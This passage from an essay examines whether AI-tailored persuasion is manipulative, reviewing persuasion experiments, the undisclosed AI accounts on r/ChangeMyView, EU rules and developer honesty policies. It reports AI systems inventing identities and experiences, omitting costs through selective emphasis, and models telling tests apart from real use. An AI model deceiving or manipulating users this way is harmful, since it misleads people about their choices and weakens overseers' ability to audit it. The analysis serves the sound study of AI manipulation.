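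People's ratings of persuasiveness can also be misleading. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people discussed a controversial topic with GPT-5. They found it more trustworthy and persuasive when it shared their opinion, while matching their personality made little or no difference. But an assistant has little room to change the minds of people it already agrees with. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites studies of conversations about charity in which a chatbot's manner changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change whether they donated.

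Analysing which strategies appear in successful conversations can also mislead. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The conversations shifted people's preferences by more than video adverts typically do, although participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes. Of the strategies the researchers analysed, personalisation was the most strongly associated with success. But a talkative, open-minded voter gives a model more information to use in personalising its answers and may also be easier to persuade, so personalisation may not have caused the success. A further experiment therefore included a group that received answers that were not personalised. *Personalized to Persuade*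 (2026) cites that experiment's result, along with that of Hackenburg and colleagues, as evidence that personalisation was ineffective.

### Choosing between three stocks

Personal data did make a clear difference in an experiment on investing. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and then rank them again. The researchers chose stocks that were about equally good, so that any ranking was defensible.

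GPT-5.4 always saw the participant's first ranking and the reasons for it. For half the participants, it also adapted its style to their personality. For an independently chosen half, it connected its arguments to their values, job, income, age and household. It might tell someone that they would rather own something that lasts than chase a quick profit. The evidence about the companies stayed the same, as did the order of the arguments.

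Connecting the arguments to people's lives raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards GPT-5.4's ranking. Matching the arguments to their personalities had no reliable effect. The personal references worked even though people noticed them and said they had felt more influenced. People didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy or more likely to be right.

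This result may be smaller than it looks. An investor loses little by switching between two stocks that are about equally good, and the personal references did not detectably change how likely people said they were to invest in each one. Still, personal details may matter more in choosing investments than in politics. Someone's age and income affect which investment suits him, just as the shopkeeper's trade affects what the tram would do for him. They are much less directly relevant to whether a country should admit more immigrants.

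The personal references had no such connection to the recommendation. The researchers assigned GPT-5.4 a ranking by rotation, regardless of who the participant was, and told it to present the ranking as its own judgement. GPT-5.4 then used details from each participant's life to justify the ranking.

### Newer models against campaign adverts

Chatbots can be very persuasive without a file on the person they are talking to. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 people. In the first of two experiments, conversations increased the share of people who supported lower, in-state college fees for immigrants living in the country illegally by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Conversations about the minimum wage had an effect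 of 13.6 points. A fault had shown people a blank page instead of the minimum-wage video, so the researchers used an earlier study to estimate the video's effect at 5.9 points.

The adverts lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while in a typical conversation the chatbot wrote over 600 words and the participant sent several replies. So the comparison shows what a campaign might gain by switching from videos to chatbots, if it could get people to talk to them. It doesn't show that a chatbot argues better than a person who has the same amount of time.

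A second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive at 18.7 points and Grok 4 the least at 11.8. An instruction to use facts and evidence, copied from Hackenburg and colleagues, raised Claude's effect from 17.4 points to 20.3 but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. The effect of telling a model to use facts depends on the model, and the same may be true of giving it personal data.

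Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, so it is hard to predict how much personalisation would add to the persuasiveness of today's models. A better model might make better use of a file on the person, or it might learn so much from their first few replies that the file would add little.

### Undisclosed persuaders on Reddit

In all these experiments, people had agreed to take part in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of r/ChangeMyView without their consent. On this Reddit forum, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how 34 accounts posted more than 1,500 comments without disclosing that they were run by AI.

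The experiment had three conditions. In the first, models wrote generic replies. In the second, they tailored replies to the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which other models had guessed from the user's past posts. In the third, a model had extra training on comments that had changed minds on the forum. For each post, the system wrote sixteen replies and posted the one that an AI judge ranked highest.

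The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment was over. When the moderators made the experiment public, users objected that nobody had asked for their consent and that the accounts had used invented identities. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. In 43% of them, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal history. In 65% it appealed to personal experience it didn't have, and in 75% it appealed to outside sources such as research or laws. Earlier studies found that most human counter-arguments on the forum claimed no authority, though those studies covered different discussions. The released comments aren't labelled by experimental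 condition, so we can't use them to determine whether tailoring made the replies more persuasive.

The replies were tailored but public, so anyone on the forum could object to a bad argument. Other users could not tell, however, that an account had invented the painful experience it described or had profiled the user it was answering. The invented experiences would have been lies even if the accounts had said the same thing to everyone.

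### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Defenders of tailored argument have a good example in DebunkBot, a chatbot that talks to people about conspiracy theories they believe. It asks each person to describe the theory and the evidence they find convincing, then responds to that evidence. According to Rahman and colleagues, these conversations reduced people's belief in their theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months.

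People can believe the same conspiracy theory because of different mistakes, so it makes sense to tailor the argument to each person, as it did for the teacher whose two pupils misread decimals in different ways.

The experiment behind the 20% figure doesn't show how much the tailoring contributed, because people in its comparison group talked to an AI about something unrelated. A good general argument against the theory might have worked nearly as well.

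DebunkBot also shows why none of these numbers measures manipulation. If a person's confidence in a theory falls from 80 to 60, the score changes by the same amount whether a chatbot corrected him or lied to him. To judge whether it manipulated him, we would also have to know whether its claims were true, what it left out, and whether he would still find its arguments convincing if he knew how it had chosen them. Knowing whether the change lasted wouldn't help. Hackenburg and colleagues found that around 40% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month, and some of what it had told people was false.

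### Five days with the same assistant

Most of these conversations lasted a few minutes, and the participants had no reason to expect to use the system again. People who use an AI assistant every day may come to trust it, tell it a great deal about themselves, and ask it about matters far from politics. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (2026) warns against applying the effect sizes from political experiments to medical advice.

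*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, and a third's had no personal information. None of the chatbots tried to persuade people of a fixed position, so the study was more about advice and trust than persuasion.

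Over the five days, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and became more willing to follow its advice. Personal information didn't make them feel closer to it. After the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice, perhaps because it seemed presumptuous. But the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember yet, so the wording of its instructions may have been the cause. By the fifth day the gap was much smaller.

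Personalisation did seem to affect how much people revealed. People in every group shared more about themselves each day, and the increase was fastest when the chatbot remembered what they had said before. An assistant with a memory may therefore collect more information about a user than the AI was given in any of the political experiments.

By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. In two of the groups, including the one whose chatbot had a memory, participants had become less comfortable asking other people. Someone who stops asking friends for advice has fewer chances to learn that they would have advised something different.

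## Whether an AI system's tailored arguments are manipulative

Suppose the Yes campaign uses a chatbot instead of Ana. It messages every voter in the town, talks privately with anyone who answers, and leads with the benefit most likely to persuade that person. Everything it says is true, but it never mentions the tax.

The campaign manager may have instructed the chatbot not to mention the tax. Or the campaign may have trained it on earlier conversations, rewarding replies that won votes, and replies that mentioned costs won fewer. In that case nobody decided to hide the tax, and perhaps nobody on the campaign knows that the chatbot leaves it out.

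If the manager gave the instruction, she is using a different tool to do what Ana did. Silence that comes from training is harder to judge, because under many theories, whether something is manipulative depends on what the manipulator was trying to do.

### Manipulation that nobody intends

Persuasion is usually intentional, so if AI systems have no intentions, it seems they can't persuade anyone. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, avoids this problem by treating AI as a persuasive technology, like radio, and holding that the people who deploy it do the persuading. McKenna adapts Mitchell and Douglas's definition so that the campaign, rather than the chatbot, rationally persuades the pensioner. The campaign may not need to know what reasons the chatbot will give him, as long as it intends the chatbot to give him some.

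We could treat manipulation the same way and hold the manager responsible for whatever the chatbot leaves out. But sometimes nobody is in the manager's position. Suppose the pensioner asks a general-purpose assistant about the tram. Its developer has no opinion about trams, but the assistant learned to play down costs because users rated cheerful answers higher during training. He gets the same one-sided answer as he would from the campaign, although nobody wanted him to believe it.

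One way to cover this case is to describe the assistant as if it had aims. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney 2024) discusses a definition from Carroll and colleagues, on which an AI system manipulates people if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change them intentionally and covertly. Tarsney objects that a system may push people consistently in one direction even if its behaviour doesn't fit any coherent set of incentives. Tarsney also denies, as Klenk does, that manipulation has to be covert.

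Klenk's theory, on which manipulators are indifferent to whether their methods reveal reasons, handles the assistant better. We can test a chatbot for something like indifference, without deciding whether it has a mind, by asking what it would have said if a worse argument had been more effective. In some of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a reward model chose the reply that it predicted would persuade best. That system would have chosen a silly rumour over a good reason whenever the rumour scored higher, so it counts as indifferent even when the reply it chose was a sound argument. A developer could instead reward a chatbot for how well people can explain both sides afterwards. The chatbot would then have to reveal reasons to score well.

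A signpost is just as insensitive to reasons, but it doesn't manipulate anyone, because its message isn't selected for its effect on the person reading it.

If a training process led the chatbot to omit the tax and nobody intended it, the pensioner has less reason to feel betrayed. Much of what was unpleasant about "Trust Me" was finding out that another person had spent two months trying to influence you. The pensioner still has just as much reason to want to know about the tax, and he can also blame the campaign for not checking.

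The charge of insincerity changes too. McKenna calls AI systems "arguers for hire" and compares them to the Sophists of ancient Greece, who taught people to argue for any conclusion they liked. A chatbot that has just argued for the tram will argue against it if asked. McKenna doesn't think this is necessarily a fault, because people with something at stake have a motive to lie. But the pensioner can treat Ana's enthusiasm for the tram as some evidence that it is a good idea. A chatbot's enthusiasm isn't evidence if the chatbot would sound just as enthusiastic for the other side, and he may be misled if he takes it for conviction.

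### Judging an argument by where it leads the listener

Tarsney looks at an AI system's effects rather than its intentions. If a system can persuade people to buy a harmful product, it is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. Tarsney also thinks AI should meet stricter standards than people do. We tolerate a car maker who boasts of a safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one, because we expect this of advertisers and they aren't much cleverer than we are. An AI system might do far more harm by being similarly selective, especially if people come to rely on it as blindly as many drivers rely on navigation apps.

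Tarsney's standard depends on what a person would think in "semi-ideal" conditions, which means that she has seen all the publicly available information relevant to a question or choice and has had enough time to think about it. It gives two definitions:

- A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions.
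- A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse in those conditions.

The conditions are only semi-ideal because Tarsney doesn't assume that the person reasons well. Tarsney deliberately leaves this out so that researchers could give people the information and the time and see what they conclude, without having to decide which conclusion is rational.

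The ten facts about the tram illustrate the definition of deception. A listener starts at 50%, hears three favourable facts from the chatbot, takes them for a random sample and moves to 89%. Suppose he would have weighed all ten facts correctly if he had heard them.

| Favourable facts among the ten | His confidence after hearing all ten | Distance from that at the start | Distance after the chatbot's argument | Is the argument deceptive? |
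|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 20% | 30 points | 69 points | Yes |
| Five | 50% | 0 points | 39 points | Yes |
| Six | 80% | 30 points | 9 points | No |
| Seven | 94% | 44 points | 5 points | No |

The chatbot says the same three true things in every row. Whether it deceives him depends on the seven facts that he doesn't hear.

Breakey would object to the third row because he thinks the listener has a claim to weigh the evidence himself. The chatbot has withheld four facts that the listener would have counted against the tram, and the listener neither expected this nor agreed to it. On Tarsney's definitions, the chatbot still hasn't deceived him about whether the tram is a good idea, and it hasn't manipulated him into voting yes if he would have endorsed that vote after hearing everything. Those definitions depend only on what he would have concluded from all the evidence.

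Tarsney defines deception relative to a question, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. If the chatbot's silence leads the pensioner to think that the tram will cost him nothing, the chatbot has deceived him about the cost, even if it has brought him closer to the right view of the tram. Many people in his position would likewise say that they would have voted yes anyway, but that somebody should have told them about the cost.

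They also disagree about honest mistakes. Suppose the chatbot tells the pensioner about free travel, unaware that the council announced that morning that it is scrapping the scheme. If this wins his vote, and he would have voted no had he seen the announcement, the chatbot has manipulated him by Tarsney's definition. Breakey wouldn't call an honest mistake manipulation, and nor would most people. Tarsney can accept this, since the definitions are meant as standards for AI systems, not as an account of what the words ordinarily mean.

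A more serious problem is that the definition may not cover all the AI paternalism Tarsney wants to rule out, such as hiding evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people will believe, correctly, that it is safe. Suppose a woman would still think the vaccine safe after reading all the evidence and considering it for a week. Hiding a frightening case report from her may only bring her closer to that view, so the definition doesn't count it as deceiving her about the vaccine's safety. A system that was good at predicting people's considered views could hide the report from exactly those people who would eventually decide the vaccine is safe. Breakey's objection that they never agreed to let anyone filter their evidence seems right here.

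The definitions also take a lot of work to apply. To measure how misleading a system is, researchers would have to compare what people believed before using it, what they believed afterward, and what they concluded after proper research. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours for a single model, and a campaign would probably use its own adapted version.

### One policy in millions of conversations

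By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. If a system regularly leaves something out, the omission can affect everyone who asks it about that subject, whereas Ana can mislead only the people she visits.

A chatbot can differ from human canvassers in consistency as well as scale. Suppose a thousand canvassers visit a million voters between them. Some canvassers hide the tax, some forget it and some bring it up, so plenty of voters hear about it and can tell the rest. If a single chatbot talks to the same million voters and always leaves out the tax, none of them hears about it from the campaign. If the omission changes one vote in a hundred, it changes 10,000 votes.

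Like Ana's neighbours, these voters can't discover the tax just by comparing what they were told. Only someone who already knows about the tax and sees enough conversations could notice that it never comes up.

McKenna describes a related harm to what the article calls the "marketplace of arguments". No one can think of every argument about a subject, so people rely on friends, newspapers, universities and think tanks for arguments. They think better if the arguments they hear are roughly representative and include all the main ones on each side. AI companies can produce huge numbers of arguments, and very few companies can afford to build the leading systems. McKenna worries that these companies could determine which arguments people come across, even if they mean well.

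AI assistants could narrow a public debate without any one conversation being manipulative. Suppose every assistant in a town mentions clean air when people ask about the tram, and none mentions the noise. Each answer might be a reasonable summary, but after a month people might be arguing about air quality without having considered noise.

Scale also has an advantage. If an assistant plays down drawbacks, its developer can correct this for everyone at once, whereas no campaign could retrain a thousand canvassers overnight. This only helps if someone finds the problem and the developer wants to correct it.

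### When persuasive arguments stop being evidence

When an argument convinces us, that is usually some evidence that its conclusion is true. In *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, Deller (2026) argues that AI threatens this connection by undermining our warrant (roughly, what entitles us to hold a belief) for beliefs we form through argument.

McKenna (2026) argues in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power* that it is easier to train an AI system to be persuasive than to be truthful, because people can tell when something has persuaded them but often can't tell whether an answer is true. AI will therefore become very good at arguing for anything, including false conclusions, and many of the persuasive arguments we meet will be bad. Once we know this, finding an argument persuasive gives us much less reason to accept it. Philosophers call such knowledge an undercutting defeater.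 For example, someone who learns that her thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees can no longer rely on the reading, though she has no reason to think that the temperature isn't 20 degrees.

Deller's point is about how many arguments are bad, not just that any argument might be, which has always been true. Similarly, jewellers used to identify diamonds by how well they conduct heat, but the test became unreliable once the market was full of moissanite, another gemstone that passes it.

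McKenna accepts the conclusion but thinks it would follow from the quantity of arguments alone, even if AI never became more persuasive than a good human writer. Suppose there are 100 persuasive arguments about a subject and 80 of them are good. AI systems then add 900 more, which are no more persuasive than the old ones, and half of these are good. Now 530 of the 1,000 arguments are good, so the chance that a persuasive argument picked at random is good falls from 80% to 53%, and nobody has time to check more than a few of the arguments.

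McKenna also doubts that Deller's argument works without this point. Intellectuals produce persuasive arguments for incompatible conclusions, so many of their arguments must be bad too, yet we don't conclude that nobody can learn from them. The best explanation may be that people write arguments slowly, which keeps the number of bad ones down.

The sheer volume of an AI's arguments may also matter within a single conversation. *Believe Me*, a newsletter essay, describes research in which AI systems were more persuasive than elite debaters and professional fundraisers. The humans caught up only when the researchers limited the AI to answers of human length and speed.

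How much harm tailored AI arguments do depends on whether true conclusions are easier to argue for. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) gives one reason for pessimism, as its title indicates. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI systems had less success arguing for a falsehood when people were already confident of the truth, but that true and false claims were equally persuasive when people were unsure. The advantage of truth was also smaller for AI than for human persuaders. People probably consult AI mostly about things they are unsure of, where truth had no advantage in the experiment.

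Deller argues that if people became suspicious enough to protect themselves from bad arguments, they would reject good ones too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the same worry, that people may become more stubborn and sceptical about every argument and so miss much of what AI could have taught them.

The argument from warrant is convincing about beliefs that rest only on how persuasive something sounded, but not everything we learn from an AI system rests on that. If the chatbot tells the pensioner about free travel and he rings the council to confirm it, he has tested the claim independently of the chatbot's eloquence. The argument shows that even an honest chatbot with a sound argument may be unable to give him good grounds for believing it, because he can't tell that chatbot from the others, but it doesn't show that the chatbot manipulated him.

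### Checks that a canvasser doesn't face

A chatbot is in some ways easier to check than Ana, because it usually leaves a transcript. The pensioner can show the transcript to his niece, and the company can search its logs for every conversation about the tram.

But a transcript contains only what the chatbot said. If the chatbot drafted sixteen replies and sent the one most likely to work, as in the Reddit experiment, the transcript won't show the other fifteen. A reader who doesn't know about the tax won't notice that the chatbot left it out. The campaign may also be the only party with all the logs, and most people wouldn't want it to publish their conversations.

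Anyone can also put the same question to the same model. A journalist could pose as an asthmatic, a shopkeeper and a pensioner in one afternoon and compare the answers. If a chatbot leaves out the tax in one in a hundred conversations, 300 test conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one omission. Nobody could test Ana this way, because she knows her neighbours.

The test works only if the chatbot treats the journalist as it treats everyone else. But it may have a file on each real voter, or remember months of earlier conversations with them. If it hides the tax only from people who have complained about money, a journalist who never does so won't discover this, however many conversations they have. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

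The pensioner can ask the chatbot for the other side. He may find this easier than asking Ana, since he doesn't have to worry about looking slow or offending her. Tarsney discusses Evans and colleagues' suggestion that users ask questions such as "Would an impartial auditor judge that your last statement was misleading?" If the system avoids careless falsehoods, its answer should reveal many of the subtler tricks.

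Tarsney thinks this is useful but not enough. People can't question most adverts. An unwary user won't think to ask, and a capable system might discourage him from asking by first winning his trust. It might also give an answer that is misleading without being false. If he asked for the case against the tram, it could list four weak objections and leave out the tax, making him more confident than before.

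Finally, he could paste the conversation into a second AI system and ask what is missing. This would help a great deal if the two systems tended to miss different things. Suppose each misses the tax 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time, but if they learned from the same material and fail in the same cases, the second adds nothing. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, warns that two AIs may be unable to catch each other's lies even if they aren't colluding. It also suggests that AI persuasion may often work by highlighting some pieces of evidence and ignoring others, which a fact-checker could easily pass as accurate.

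### Where current rules draw the line

The European Union's AI Act bans some AI manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and meet further conditions about their effects. The European Commission explains these in guidelines, which *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes as non-binding. All four conditions in the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* have to hold at once:

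| Condition | Does the campaign's chatbot meet it? |
|---|---|
| Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system. | Yes. |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. | Arguably. The Commission counts misleading information as well as false information. |
| The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. | Perhaps. An informed decision requires knowing the risks and benefits of each option, and the voters don't know about the tax. |
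| The resulting behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. | Probably not, if the tax rise is modest. |

One example of a manipulative technique in the Commission's guidelines is an AI system that "tailors highly persuasive messages based on an individual's personal data" to the point of causing significant harm. The guidelines also cite European consumer law, under which accurate information can be misleading because of how a trader presents it. So a campaign can't defend its chatbot just by showing that everything it said was true.

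The European Commission states that the ban can apply even where no human intended the manipulation, for instance because the system learned it in training. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), however, reads the Commission's guidelines as requiring an intention to cause significant harm. On the Commission's account, the chatbot that learned to avoid the tax could fall under the ban as easily as the one instructed to. A provider has a defence if the manipulation is merely incidental and the provider took suitable precautions.

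The Commission distinguishes all this from "lawful persuasion". Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the example of personalised recommendations that use transparent algorithms. According to Privacy World, lawful persuasion is transparent and respects individual autonomy. It isn't obvious that the chatbot meets this standard, since the voters may know that it personalises its messages without knowing that it avoids mentioning the tax. But that probably won't matter in law, because of the condition about harm. This article allows manipulation that doesn't distort people's behaviour too much or hurt them too badly. If the tax were high enough to force pensioners out of their homes, the chatbot would be much closer to being prohibited.

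Penalties can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission interprets the ban narrowly because the penalties are so large. Amendments in 2026 added two prohibitions. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* explains that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force.

Some of the rules that AI companies have set for their own models are stricter about omissions. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells its model Claude not to create false impressions, including through "technically true statements" and "selective emphasis". If the pensioner asked Claude how to vote and it mentioned only the free travel, hoping that he would assume there was no cost, it would break this rule even if the tax was too low to hurt him. Anthropic also treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't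 be comfortable disclosing, which is close to a publicity test.

These honesty rules cover only Claude's sincere assertions, which don't include persuasive essays requested by users. If Ana asked Claude to write three doorstep speeches, Anthropic would have it consider the harm they might do, which would probably be slight. So the rules might prevent Claude from treating the pensioner as Ana did, but still allow it to help her do so. The campaign's chatbot is an intermediate case. Anthropic lets businesses limit what Claude discusses, but not use it to deceive users in ways that damage their interests. We are then back to our original question of whether silence about the tax does that.

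In the 2025 versions of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as a form of steering. This clearly covers an assistant that favours trams without being told to, but applies less clearly to the campaign's chatbot, because the agenda is the campaign's. A separate rule allows persuasive political writing for a general audience but not the targeted manipulation of particular people or groups. A leaflet listing the tram's benefits would therefore be acceptable. A message written for one man with asthma might not be, depending on whether a true and relevant argument can be manipulative because the writer chose it for him. The rule doesn't define manipulation, so it leaves that philosophical dispute unresolved.

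### Annotations, prompts and warnings

Tarsney proposes two safeguards that bring people closer to semi-ideal conditions by giving them more information. One is defensive systems, which are AIs that detect misleading statements by other AIs and add the missing context. When the chatbot praised the free travel, a defensive system might add that the plan would also raise local taxes. Developers could train the system to make the statements that bring people's views closest to what others concluded after long research. It could also track which models and campaigns regularly mislead people.

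Governments could require such notes, companies could agree to add them, or a charity could offer them through a browser plug-in. A compulsory system would be dangerous if its makers had political aims, so Tarsney would want strong assurances that it was neutral, which might come from training it on the judgements of a random sample of the population. Campaigns could still argue one-sidedly, but voters would hear a reply. This should suit private conversations better than most remedies, because the reply arrives in the same conversation and the voter doesn't have to find someone else to discuss the argument with.

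The other safeguard is "extreme transparency". Some laws already require AI systems to identify themselves as AI. Tarsney would go further and have AI-generated content carry a record of three things:

- the exact version of the model that produced it
- the prompt, meaning the instructions and information that someone gave the model
- the model's full output, before anyone edited it

Publishing the prompt would expose a manager who had told the chatbot not to mention the tax. If she had put each voter's file in the prompt, it would also show the voter what the campaign knew about him. But if the chatbot had learned in training not to mention the tax, the prompt wouldn't reveal this, since it might just say "discuss the tram". To find out, voters would need to know which version of the chatbot they were talking to, and someone would need to have tested that version. Tarsney adds that these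 rules will be much easier to enforce if only a few companies control the most capable models than if anyone can run a copy.

Warning people that a message has been tailored to them doesn't seem to protect them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, ran three experiments with 1,767 people in total. They chose real political adverts from Facebook that either matched or didn't match each participant's openness to experience, a personality trait. Some of the matching adverts came with a pop-up, which in the later experiments warned that the advert appeared to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you". People found matching adverts more persuasive, and the warning made no meaningful difference.

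These were ratings of short adverts, not changes of mind after a conversation, and the adverts were tailored more in style than in the reasons they gave. The result may mean that warnings are too weak to help people resist manipulation. But an advert that works just as well after a warning doesn't depend on hiding that it is tailored, so in that respect it passes the publicity test. Someone who prefers a certain style of advert may still prefer it when they know why they are seeing it.

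A warning that an argument was tailored doesn't reveal what the argument left out, which matters most. Telling the pensioner that the chatbot chose the free travel argument for him gives him some reason to be cautious, but he still doesn't know about the tax. Knowing that he is dealing with an AI may also make him a little more careful. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports that people in debates were more critical of the arguments when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved.

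In the experiment with three stocks, personal references swayed investors who had noticed them. Rahman and colleagues therefore question whether awareness is enough to protect people's autonomy, and suggest making an AI's goals visible as well as its use of personal information. Their participants learned only afterwards that GPT-5.4 hadn't chosen the ranking it defended. An investor who knows that an adviser has mentioned his job may reasonably think that the advice suits him, but he would think differently if he saw the adviser's prompt.
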